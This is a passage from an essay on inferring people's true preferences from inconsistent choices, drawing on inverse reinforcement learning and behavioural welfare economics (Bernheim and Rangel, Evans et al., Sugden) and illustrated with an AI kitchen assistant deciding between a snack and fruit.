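P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

The number σ sets how random the choices look. V(s) is σ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/σ) over the available actions, which is a smoothed version of the value of the best action.

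Economists derive the logit formula by assuming that choices depend partly on passing tastes the observer cannot see. If those tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices fit the formula. In 1987, John Rust extended this model from single decisions to sequences of decisions, and economists call the extended model dynamic discrete choice.

Machine learning researchers started from the fact that many policies can match the same feature counts, a problem that Abbeel and Ng's method leaves open. Suppose a person takes a snack 75% of the time and otherwise an apple or a pear, and the only recorded features are "treat" and "health". Any split between apples and pears fits these counts. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random policy (the one with the most entropy) that matches the counts. Here it gives apples and pears 12.5% each, since the features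 favour neither. For sequences of decisions, this principle leads to the formula above. An early version, applied to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes set aside for testing.

Rawat and Rust show that the two derivations give the same choice probabilities. In the economists' version, people act on passing tastes, and the average value of those tastes equals the entropy that machine learning researchers add to the reward. This lets each field borrow the other's methods. Machine learning researchers can handle far larger problems, while economists have spent longer studying what can and cannot be inferred from such data.

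But this shared model doesn't allow for people making systematic mistakes, so a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit will look like someone who wants to smoke. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who cannot optimise perfectly.

The model does contain beliefs, though, because V(s′) depends on what the person expects to happen next. Researchers usually assume that these expectations are correct and solve for the reward. Rawat and Rust point out that when the reward is known, researchers can instead infer beliefs from choices. Their example is professional tennis. A server wants to win the game, so Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) could set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. They then used the directions in which players served at each score to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances.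 They attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

This applies the reasoning in Kőszegi and Rabin's coin bet to real data. The analysts knew what the player wanted, so they could interpret a departure from the best strategy as a false belief. They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. In most of life, the observer doesn't know the reward and is trying to infer it. Other researchers have begun to include limits on thinking in the model itself. Hoiles and colleagues (2020), who studied comments on YouTube, assumed that acquiring information takes mental effort, and inferred the amount of effort along with the reward.

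### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) goes further and treats preferences, beliefs and biases as all unknown at once. It uses a gridworld, a simple map on which a simulated person moves from square to square, looking for somewhere to eat. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop.

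Alice sets out along the shortest route to the café, which passes the second doughnut shop, and when she gets near the shop she goes in. Her path makes no sense if she simply wanted doughnuts, because the other branch was closer to where she started, or if she simply wanted the café, because she never got there.

Evans and colleagues explain her behaviour with hyperbolic discounting. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. This fraction falls steeply at first and then flattens out. With k = 1 and a step of one day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44, while $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When day 30 comes, they will want the $100 instead.

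People who discount like this may or may not foresee the change in their preferences. A *naive* agent plans as if its future self will weigh the options as it does now. Alice is naive, so she leaves home expecting to walk past the doughnuts. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own future choices correctly. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop.

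A simplified calculation shows how much we can infer from Alice's detour. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 to her, and the café is worth C. The nearer doughnut shop is 9 steps from her starting point, and the café is 12 steps away, 2 of them beyond the second doughnut shop.

| Where Alice is | Doughnut, discounted | Café, discounted | What her choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, heading for the café | 10/(1 + 9) = 1 | C/(1 + 12) = C/13 | C is more than 13 |
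| At the door of the second doughnut shop, going in | 10/(1 + 0) = 10 | C/(1 + 2) = C/3 | C is less than 30 |

So the café is worth between 13 and 30 to her. She prefers it to the doughnut even though she ate the doughnut. If the café were worth less than 13, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more than 30, she would have resisted the doughnut.

A real observer does not know k, or whether Alice is naive, or what she knows about the shops. Evans and colleagues therefore describe each possible person by five things: their beliefs about the world, the value they put on each restaurant, whether they discount and if so whether they are naive or sophisticated, how strongly they discount, and how much random noise there is in their choices. The inference then goes as follows:

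1. Give every combination of the five a starting probability. Evans and colleagues spread it evenly over a limited range for each.
2. For each combination, compute how likely such a person would be to take the observed route.
3. Multiply the two numbers, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

This is Bayes' rule, which gives a probability for each full explanation of the behaviour. To find the probability that the person prefers, say, the café to the doughnut, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the explanations in which the café is worth more to them.

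The example can be extended to include false beliefs. Suppose Beth's longer route also goes past the noodle shop, which is closed today. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles, not known that the shop was closed, and settled for the café. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if she knew it was closed. An algorithm that assumed she had full knowledge would miss the second explanation, just as an observer who assumed that Norma knew what was in the yellow box would conclude that she likes pears.

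In one test, the simulated person goes out three times, eats at the doughnut shop twice, and eats at the café once after taking Beth's detour. A standard model infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The model with biases gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and a higher one if very noisy behaviour is given a lower prior probability. The detour is strong evidence because someone who wanted doughnuts would have no reason to make it.

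Evans and colleagues then checked whether ordinary people reason in this way:

- They told 120 people that the person on the map knew all the facts, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. These judges rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.
- Another 31 people explained Alice's route in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, without any background information. The three kinds of explanation that they gave most often were also the three that scored highest in the model. Both people and model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking the second doughnut shop better, over temptation. One reason is that temptation explains Alice's route only if the value of the café falls within a narrow range.
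- Finally, 50 people saw the three trips and said which restaurant the person preferred. 54% said the café, compared with the model's 0.59.

The match between 54% and 0.59 is weaker evidence than it looks. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The two numbers also measure different things, a share of people and a degree of confidence. Still, about half the judges picked the restaurant the person had visited less often, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were just counting visits.

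The larger limitation is that Alice and Beth are fictional, so there is no fact about what they really prefer. The experiments show that the model's inferences resemble those of human onlookers, but onlookers can be wrong about other people. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work. They did show that, given a precise account of how someone errs, a computer can infer a preference that goes against the person's most frequent choice and estimate how uncertain that inference is.

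### Solving for the pull of the snack

The same reasoning gives the kitchen assistant an answer. Let v be the value of the snack minus the value of the fruit, by the person's own considered standard. Suppose that having the snack within reach adds a pull of b, which affects the choice but not how good the snack is for the person. A week ahead there is no pull. The logit formula turns the two sets of records into two equations:

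- Week ahead: v = ln(0.20/0.80) = −ln 4 ≈ −1.39
- On the spot: v + b = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Subtracting one from the other gives b = ln 3 + ln 4 = ln 12 ≈ 2.48, so immediacy multiplies the odds of choosing the snack by 12, from 1:4 to 3:1. Since v is negative, the assistant serves the fruit.

The mix of records the developer happens to collect now affects only how precise the estimates are, whereas without a model of the mistake it changed the answer. The developer can also use b where there are no advance orders, if it is reasonable to assume that the pull is equally strong. Suppose the person chooses between a different snack and the same fruit, and takes the snack on the spot 95% of the time. The observed gap is ln 19 ≈ 2.94, and subtracting the pull leaves 0.46 in the snack's favour, so the assistant should serve the snack. The break-even point is 12 times in 13, or about 92%.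 The method therefore still favours a snack over healthier food if the person likes the snack enough.

All of this assumes that b is a mistake. The bettor's belief about the coin was false and could be checked against the actual odds, but there is no such check for whether the pull of a snack is a lapse or part of the pleasure of eating when hungry. If b counted towards welfare, the arithmetic would be the same, but the assistant would serve the snack. Bernheim raises this as a general objection to inverting models of decision-making, since rival models can fit the same choices but imply different conclusions about welfare.

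The assumption that advance orders are free of error is also doubtful. In the Amsterdam study, hungry employees ordered less fruit than those who had just eaten, as projection bias predicts. Hunger shifted their orders towards the unhealthy options by about 0.8 on the logit scale. If the person in the example orders while hungry, the true v is below −1.39, which strengthens the case for fruit. But people may also order more fruit than they want because the sacrifice is a week away. If that shifts their orders towards fruit by more than 1.39, the assistant should serve the snack.

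## The view that only some choices deserve deference

Recovering the preference behind a mistake requires a model of the mistake, and models that fit the same records can give different answers about which food a person prefers. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a method in which the analyst only has to decide which of a person's choices to respect. The method counts one option as better than another only where those choices agree.

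### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the set of options available and the frame, such as a default, the order of a list or the day the person decides. The analyst decides which combinations of options and frame count as evidence. Within those combinations, x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available.

In Bernheim's example, Norma always chooses an apple when one is available and never chooses an orange when she could have another fruit. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the frame. Swapping her orange for another fruit makes her better off, but the rule does not determine whether swapping her pear for a banana does. If her choices were fully consistent and never depended on the frame, P\* would be the same as ordinary revealed preference.

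The result depends on what the analyst counts as part of an option and what as part of its frame. If every detail belonged to the option, no option would appear twice and past choices would be no guide to new ones. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that the person hands the decision to someone else. Whatever stays the same belongs to the option, and the rest belongs to the frame. A car's colour stays the same, but the moment at which the person chooses does not, because the person is no longer choosing. This test suits an AI assistant, which makes decisions on someone's behalf. For the kitchen assistant, the person's hunger while eating is part of the option, and their hunger while deciding is part of the frame.

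A welfare ranking that contained a cycle would be useless, because an assistant could swap an apple for a pear, the pear for a banana and the banana for an apple, and count every swap as an improvement. P\* has no cycles. If a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a all held, then with all three available, a would rule out choosing b, b would rule out choosing c, and c would rule out choosing a. But the person must choose something, so the three rankings cannot all hold. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

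The proof needs the evidence to cover every finite set of options, and it needs the person to pick something from each set (which may be "nothing", if that is on offer). Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a when offered two at a time. If those three choices are the only evidence, P\* goes in a circle. If we then learn that they pick a when offered all three, they have chosen a with c available as well as c with a available, so P\* no longer ranks those two and the circle breaks. Real records rarely include every set of options, so an analyst usually has to predict the missing choices from a model of behaviour.

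Bernheim and Rangel call P\* the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. A criterion overrules choice if the person picks y from some set, in a frame that counts, and the criterion rates something else in that set as better. A criterion that ranks nothing would never overrule choice, but it would give no guidance. If P\* does not rank x above y, the person must have chosen y at some point with x available, so a criterion that does rank x above y overrules that choice. Any criterion that never overrules choice can therefore rank only pairs that P\* ranks too. Bernheim later also required a criterion to accept every unambiguous choice, which leaves P\* as the only candidate.

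A rule that never overrules a choice has some odd results. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who chooses strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavours. The rule treats both buying nothing and buying strawberry as acceptable when there are thirty, because the shopper did the first when faced with all thirty and the second when the decision was easier.

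When choices conflict, the rule can still give a range. Bernheim considers someone whose minimum selling price for an object varies from $3 to $5, depending on the frame. Owning the object is therefore worth between $3 and $5 to them. A scheme that supplied it for $2 would make them better off, and one that charged $6 would make them worse off. At $4, the rule can't determine whether they would be better or worse off unless the analyst finds a reason to disregard some of the frames.

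### Which choices to discard

Bernheim's 2016 method has two steps:

1. Discard the choices that do not merit deference.
2. Rank the options by applying P\* to the choices that remain, and accept any gaps in the ranking.

He decides which choices to discard by distinguishing direct from indirect judgments. He always defers to direct judgments, such as Norma's taste in fruit. He defers to an indirect judgment, such as her choice between the red and yellow boxes, only if the person correctly understands how the options lead to outcomes. Norma's choice fails this test because she had forgotten what was in the yellow box.

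Bernheim defines a choice as a mistake if it meets two conditions. First, the person understood the options or their outcomes in a way that conflicts with the information they had, which he calls characterisation failure. Second, they would have chosen another of the options in a setting without that failure. Norma meets the first condition because she thinks the yellow box holds bananas. But if she prefers pears to apples, she would pick the same box even if she knew what was in it, so her choice is not a mistake. An observer can test whether it was by letting her look inside both boxes and choose again.

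This definition avoids the circular reasoning that Bernheim finds in much of the literature, where economists define mistakes as departures from true preferences and then infer true preferences from choices that are not mistaken. It also limits which preferences an economist can attribute to people. Suppose Norman never orders salad, and an economist says that he prefers it but orders other dishes out of habit. Bernheim would want to see some setting in which Norman does order salad. If there is none, he suspects that the economist has made the preference up.

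The analyst does not need a full account of the error. Knowing that Norma forgot about the pears is enough, whatever she expected to find instead. Kőszegi and Rabin measured what their bettor believed about the coin and used that belief to infer the bettor's preference. Bernheim instead proposes renaming the two sides of the coin in every round, so that heads becomes "dogs", then "Wilma", then "cabernet", without telling the bettor which side is which. The odds stay the same, but the bettor can no longer see a run of heads and so has no reason to think tails is due. The analyst can use these bets and discard the original ones.

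The same approach works where nobody knows the true odds. Norma would pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She recalls passing 70% of her recent science tests, but the true figure is 90%. When reminded of this, she would pay up to $80. If the analyst can find no other fact she has wrong, the analyst uses the second valuation instead of the first. If she turned down the security at $70 before the reminder, her faulty memory cost her $10.

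A test can provide evidence of a misunderstanding. Bernheim describes an experiment he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi on two kinds of investment. In a simplified version, one is $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days, and the other is a promise of $24 in 15 days. They are worth the same to within a few cents, but someone who forgets that interest compounds will think the first pays only $19. If a person offers less for the first investment and fails a test on compound interest, the analyst discards their choices about the first and uses their choices about the second to judge what the first is worth to them. By this standard, a lesson on compound interest left people no better off overall, although it improved their understanding and raised their valuations, as expected. They had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson, not to its content.

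What people say afterwards can also help identify mistaken choices, but regret alone doesn't show that a choice was mistaken. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may just have changed her mind. If she says she forgot there were pears inside, she has identified a false belief.

If people choose differently when the same options are framed differently, it doesn't follow that either choice was a mistake. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when it is added at the till, and they treated the purchases made when the tags left out the tax as the mistaken ones. Bernheim thinks they assumed this without showing it. Chetty, Looney and Kroft's own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Perhaps the tags that included it made people dwell on handing money to the government.

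Other economists have looked for warning signs that are easier to observe. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian argue that choices are more likely to depart from what people really want under five conditions: people choose passively, the options are complex, people have little experience of them, a third party is marketing something, or costs and benefits arrive at different times. They suggest giving more weight to active decisions, where there is no default, and to the choices people settle on after long experience. On Bernheim's definition, a warning sign is only a reason to look for a misunderstanding, since a worker may leave a form at its default after thinking hard about it.

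Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, cite Bernheim's essay *What Is a Mistake?* (2025) for the view that, under classical liberalism, anyone who overrules a free choice must meet a high standard of proof. They also doubt that anyone could prove a mistake in a person's basic objectives. Suppose a critic says that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to health. The critic might show that these people have never considered the health risks, or that they underestimate them, but both are failures of understanding, not mistakes in their objectives. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the critic has no further fact that would show a mistake.

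The same paper tests how well an analyst can detect failures of understanding. In some of its tasks, subjects chose between two fixed payments, at least one of which they had to calculate, so one answer was objectively right. Before each choice, they filled in a table with each option's possible payments and their probabilities. Subjects picked the smaller payment 11% of the time. In about a quarter of these errors they had filled in the table correctly, so an analyst who used the table to check their understanding would have missed the error. The analyst would also have discarded about 17% of the correct choices.

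Two broader tests gave conflicting results. One treats low confidence as a sign of error, and the other looks for the same pattern of behaviour in a similar task where it is clearly wrong. When Bernheim and colleagues applied them to people's dislike of small gambles, the second test classed the dislike as a mistake, but the first classed the lack of it as a mistake. People's low confidence often reflected only the chance that the gamble would turn out badly. Enke and Graeber had earlier linked people's uncertainty about their own decisions to unusual choices. They reply that this link may reflect imperfect information, which need not imply mistakes or unusual preferences.

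Wrongly discarding a sound choice usually does more harm than missing a mistake. Discarding choices can only add rankings to P\*, because it removes choices that would have contradicted them. Discarding a sound choice can therefore produce a ranking that the person would reject. A missed mistake usually conflicts with the person's better choices, which leaves the options unranked. But if people make the same mistake in every frame, the rule will treat it as a preference.

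### Pension defaults

The best-known application is to 401(k) plans, the pensions that many American employers offer. Raising the default contribution, for example from 0% to 3% of salary, strongly affects how much employees put in. Economists have explained this by procrastination, by inattention and by a tendency to take the default as a target. Anyone who wants to infer what employees really prefer has to pick one of these explanations, and which one they pick could affect which default looks best.

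Bernheim reports a 2015 study, written with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov, that evaluated defaults under several explanations and several views of which frames count. In the ordinary frame, workers behave as if changing their contribution were extremely costly. In other frames, such as one where they commit a day in advance to making the decision, the apparent cost would be very small. The choice of frame made surprisingly little difference to the evaluation, because only workers who opt out incur the cost, and they are mostly the ones for whom it is low.

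For example, suppose 20 of every 100 workers opt out and act as if this costs them $100 each, while the other 80 act as if it would cost them $3,000 each. The average apparent cost is $2,420 per worker. But the 80 never pay it, so the total incurred is 20 × $100 = $2,000, or $20 per worker across all 100. Counting the cost in full rather than ignoring it therefore changes the result by only $20 per worker.

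Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck take a different approach in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, published in 2020. They look at the people whose choice does not change with the frame. In a hypothetical firm, 50% of workers enrol in the pension when they have to opt in, and 90% enrol when they have to opt out. Each worker sees only one of the two forms, so nobody can say which individuals would have chosen differently. But if the two groups are comparable, and nobody defies the default by enrolling only when the form leaves them out, we can work out how many workers there are of each type:

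| Type of worker | When they must opt in | When they must opt out | Number in every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrols | Enrols | Enrols | 50 |
| Never enrols | Stays out | Stays out | 10 |
| Follows the default | Stays out | Enrols | 40 |

The 50 workers who enrol by opting in would also enrol if they had to opt out, and the 10 who opt out would also stay out if they had to opt in. Of these 60 consistent choosers, 50, or 83%, prefer enrolment. This figure depends on the assumption about defiers. If 5 workers in every 100 defied the default, 45 would always enrol and 5 never would, so the share would be 90%. The method also counts consistent choices as preferences even when they rest on a mistake, such as when a worker stays out both times because they wrongly think the employer can take the money back.

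The other 40 might all prefer to enrol, or none of them might, so the share of all workers who prefer enrolment could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Getting a single figure requires an assumption about how people's preferences relate to their tendency to follow defaults. If the two are unrelated, the 83% applies to everyone. But they may well be related, for example if people who follow the default have less money to spare and so more reason to stay out. Ludwig and colleagues point out that people often comply with a nudge mindlessly or in confusion, which reveals little about what is good for them.

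If default-followers and consistent choosers differ only in an observed characteristic such as income, an analyst can calculate the share of consistent choosers who prefer enrolment in each income group, then weight the results by the number of default-followers in each. The analyst can also look for something that makes more people choose consistently without changing what they want. Suppose the firm introduces a simpler form, after which 55% enrol when they must opt in and 75% when they must opt out. Now 55 workers in every 100 always enrol and 25 never do. If everyone who was consistent before still is, the simpler form has made 20 more people consistent. Only 5 of them prefer enrolment, which casts doubt on applying the 83% to the remaining default-followers. The new form also narrows the range for the share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment to between 55% and 75%.

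A nudge can also be judged by the choices a person makes in a third frame. Bernheim imagines that Norman saves nothing if left alone, and saves 10% of his income after seeing advertisements of happy retirees on cruise ships. The advertisements teach him nothing, and he understands little about personal finance in either case, so Bernheim discards both choices. After a neutral adviser explains the consequences, Norman chooses to save 8%, and he would prefer saving 10% to saving nothing. The advertisements therefore make him better off by his own informed judgment.

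### The snack and a set of rewards

In the snack example, P\* taken literally ranks neither option above the other, even within a single frame, because the person sometimes chooses each. To get any further, we have to treat the less common choice in each frame as noise. The person then counts as choosing the snack on the spot and the fruit a week ahead, so P\* still ranks neither above the other.

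It will rank them if the developer discards one of the frames. The fruit ranks higher if the on-the-spot choices are discarded, and the snack ranks higher if the advance orders are. Bernheim and Rangel discuss such a reversal. Some people trust the earlier choice because it is made away from temptation, and others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle which one to trust.

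Bernheim's test for discarding a choice is whether the person misunderstood something, and nothing in the basic example suggests that they did. At four o'clock the person can see the snack and knows how it tastes. But if they placed the advance order on a full stomach and, when asked, predicted that they would not be hungry at four, the order rested on a false forecast. If they think the snack is a health food, the on-the-spot choice is suspect. Bernheim accepts this kind of argument for addiction, citing research in which addictive drugs disrupt the brain system that learns which cues predict a reward. He does not extend it to every case where people give in to something they had planned to resist.

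To apply the two-step method to training data, a developer first selects or weights records by the conditions under which people chose. A video service could ignore anything that started playing automatically, and a grocery assistant could ignore items that a shopper left in a pre-filled basket. To tell which records to drop, the developer needs to know the circumstances of each choice. The warning signs listed by Beshears and his co-authors suggest recording whether there was a default, how many options there were, whether the person had tried them before, whether there was an advertisement, and how long the person would wait for the result.

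Ludwig and colleagues suggest a test that could help with this step. A developer gives a small random sample of users further information and suggestions, and sees who changes their choice. People who have already reached a considered choice should be less likely to change it. The developer could use the test to find conditions under which choices are stable, though some users may change their choice simply because the system suggested it.

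The second step is to keep a set of possible rewards instead of one. The developer fits a separate reward to the choices made in each remaining frame, and the system treats x as better than y only if every reward ranks x higher. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this gives the same result as P\* when the person could face any set of options in any of the frames and chooses consistently within each. The table uses the rewards worked out earlier for the snack and the fruit, with the fruit set at zero, and adds invented values for some stale crackers.

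| Option | Reward fitted to on-the-spot choices | Reward fitted to week-ahead orders |
|---|---|---|
| Snack | 1.10 | −1.39 |
| Fruit | 0 | 0 |
| Stale crackers | −2.00 | −3.00 |

Both rewards rank the crackers last, so the assistant can rule them out without deciding which frame to trust. The two rewards rank the snack and the fruit differently, so the assistant could ask the person or set out both.

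A system trained on a weighted mixture of the records gives a single answer, which depends on weights that someone has to choose. The trained system contains no trace of the disagreement, whereas keeping two rewards leaves it visible.

A developer who needs one answer could choose the option with the smaller possible loss. Serving the snack could lose 1.39, if the week-ahead reward is right, while serving the fruit could lose 1.10, so the assistant would serve the fruit. But these losses are on different scales, because the logit formula expresses each in units of the noise in its own frame. If the person chooses 30% more erratically when hungry, the 1.10 becomes 1.43 on the week-ahead scale, and the assistant would serve the snack instead.

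### When the rule gives no verdict

P\* may fail to rank options so often that it is of little use. Once a person has faced two options together, evidence from a new frame can remove a ranking between them but never create one. A company with years of records from phones, shops and televisions will find that users have at some point chosen almost anything over almost anything else. A single accidental click is enough to remove a ranking unless the developer filters out noise first. Bernheim and Rangel concede that, if the evidence covered every conceivable situation, inconsistencies might make choice essentially useless as a guide. An analyst would then have to leave out the situations that confuse or manipulate people.

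Bernheim replies that gaps in the ranking reflect the limits of our knowledge, and that admitting them is honest. An analyst who wants a sharper answer can go back to the first step and look for evidence that some choices rest on misunderstandings. He adds that the rule can give clear answers even when choices conflict a great deal, as it did with pension defaults.

This is a good reply for an economist advising on policy, who can report a range and say which assumptions would narrow it. The pension result, however, depended on a special feature of the problem, which is that the people with the highest apparent costs never pay them. Nothing similar helps with the snack. More evidence may not help either, because on Bernheim's own view a conflict can remain after every misunderstanding has gone. He thinks people weigh up the different aspects of an experience afresh each time they choose,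 and that the context can change the weights. (Robert Sugden has criticised the search for hidden preferences in behavioural economics, but Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands his objections.)

When a person's earlier and later choices conflict, many economists would side with the earlier, more far-sighted one. Bernheim objects that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people near death tend to regret having worked too much. He wonders whether these economists are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them. He also does not want to settle such conflicts with happiness surveys, and uses people's reports of their well-being mainly to predict what they would choose if they understood the options.

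A kitchen assistant still has to serve something at four o'clock. It can let the person decide, but it has to choose when to ask. The person will probably choose fruit if asked a week ahead and the snack if asked at four. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no reason to prefer either time.

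## The view that there is no hidden preference to recover

There may be no reason to favour the choice made at either time, because the person has no settled ranking of the snack and the fruit and works one out whenever the question comes up. If so, a developer who tries to infer which food the person really prefers is looking for something that does not exist. Infante and colleagues make this objection to most of behavioural welfare economics.

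### Joe and SuperReasoner

Infante and colleagues criticise what Daniel Hausman called preference purification. An economist who does this treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues count Kőszegi and Rabin's method as an example, and think Bernheim and Rangel's is similar.

People who hold this view accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often miss the cheapest one, and it seems safe to assume they would rather pay less. Price gives an independent way to rank those offers, but there is no similar way to rank a coffee mug against money. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could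 choose between a mug and money treated the mug as worth $3.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, so the gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Purifiers need a standard that settles such cases. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised nudges, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues try this standard on Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes either cream cake or fruit, depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

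1. To find out what Joe really prefers, imagine him without any of those limitations. Call the result SuperReasoner. He has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and is otherwise exactly like Joe.
2. SuperReasoner knows everything the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He also knows that an item's position on the counter does not make it more valuable.
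3. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment. If a formula settled that, he could compute the answer, but neither behavioural economics nor the theory of rational choice gives any reason to think there is one.
4. Suppose, then, that his reasoning leaves the question open. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by acting on it.
5. So SuperReasoner's choice can also depend on the display, and imagining away Joe's limitations has not uncovered a preference.

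If a truly rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held that preference all along.

To avoid this result, a purifier has to assume that Joe contains an agent with a complete ranking that displays don't affect, and that Joe's psychology is a shell that gets in this agent's way. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has explained how such an agent would think. One candidate is the reflective half of the mind, in theories that divide the mind into a fast, automatic half and a slow, reflective one. But the reflective half evolved later and seems mainly to help when the automatic half has difficulty. Psychologists have given no reason to expect that it could rank everything consistently by itself.

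Step 4 is a supposition, so the argument shows only that careful thought *might* leave Joe's question open. Some people in Joe's position would surely conclude that they want the fruit. The argument still establishes that a purifier has to show in each case that reflection would produce an answer, rather than assume it.

### As if they held a false belief

Some economists correct people's choices with a formula. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker designed one for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky options. The doctor fits prospect theory to these answers, a model in which people give probabilities too much or too little weight. The doctor then replaces the patient's weights with the true probabilities and works out what the patient would choose.

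Infante and colleagues apply this to the Allais paradox, which involves four gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of $2.5 million | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Let winning nothing be worth 0, and write u for the value of $500,000 and U for the value of $2.5 million. If people weight each prize by its probability, as the standard theory of rational choice requires, then preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

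u > 0.10U + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.10U

while preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means that 0.10U > 0.11u. Both cannot be true. Prospect theory explains the pattern by saying that a fall from 100% to 99% feels larger than a fall from 11% to 10%.

The doctor's formula treats that feeling as an error about probability. But the people who make these choices have just read the probabilities, and if asked for the chance of winning nothing in gamble 2, they would presumably say "1%". They choose *as if* they held a false belief, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin's coin bettor may actually hold one. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist*, argues that the correction is problematic even for someone who accepts the standard theory as the right way to choose, partly because the fitted model's value function may not measure what its proponents intend.

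Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor may use the formula to resolve inconsistencies in the data, since the doctor has to decide somehow. They object to the claim that the patient already had the resulting consistent preferences. By the same reasoning, a developer could fit one reward to a person's conflicting food choices and use it as a convenient summary. The calculation that led the kitchen assistant to serve fruit could still be used as such a summary, but it would no longer show that the snack was a mistake.

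### Preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists think that people construct preferences when they need them. Still, one person can have some preferences that are settled and others that are not. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives the example of Maryanne, a long-time vegetarian who is very unlikely to order a steak. But she may make up her ranking of unfamiliar vegetarian dishes as she reads the menu in a Chinese restaurant, and could have ranked them differently at another time of day or if the menu had used another font.

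Asking people what they want can also change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People's answers also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An assistant that asks "snack or fruit?" every afternoon may therefore help create the preference it records.

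### Sugden's alternative

Sugden proposes to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, without asking which choices are good for them. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he compares this with choosing a pension at 30. Other things being equal, a larger pension is better than a smaller one, even if you don't know whether at 80 you will want to spend it on a world cruise, dementia care or finding homes for stray dogs. A financial adviser can recommend the larger pension without any theory of what matters in your life, and Sugden offers citizens the same kind of advice about markets and governments. Citizens who know that their choices vary with the context may still want public officials to respect them.

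By this standard, the kitchen assistant should keep both foods in the house and hand over whichever the person asks for. It doesn't have to decide whether the four o'clock choice is a mistake. But the standard doesn't determine which food to put at the front of the shelf, because the person can reach both either way.

It also fits badly with people who want fewer options. The owner of the smart pantry, for example, kept only small bags of Doritos in the house to limit later snacking. Sugden concedes that the book under discussion says little about people who know they lack self-control and want to restrict their later choices, and that its scepticism about how common they are was perhaps too casual.

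Sugden accepts correcting errors that people acknowledge. Most of us would admit that we don't read all the small print when we renew an insurance policy, so we might welcome a regulator who makes insurers display the most important clauses clearly. Sunstein defends rules that require manufacturers to sell more fuel-efficient cars, arguing that buyers neglect fuel costs. Sugden replies that this argument works only if the buyers agree that they do. A developer could similarly have an assistant correct only the mistakes that its user admits to making. It would then help the pantry owner with the Doritos without interfering with someone who simply likes them.

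### What Bernheim defends

*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and sets out some limitations of the opportunity approach. But Bernheim and Sugden agree on a good deal. Bernheim had already argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) that welfare economics should not presuppose "true preferences". He and Sugden disagree about what an economist can still do without such preferences.

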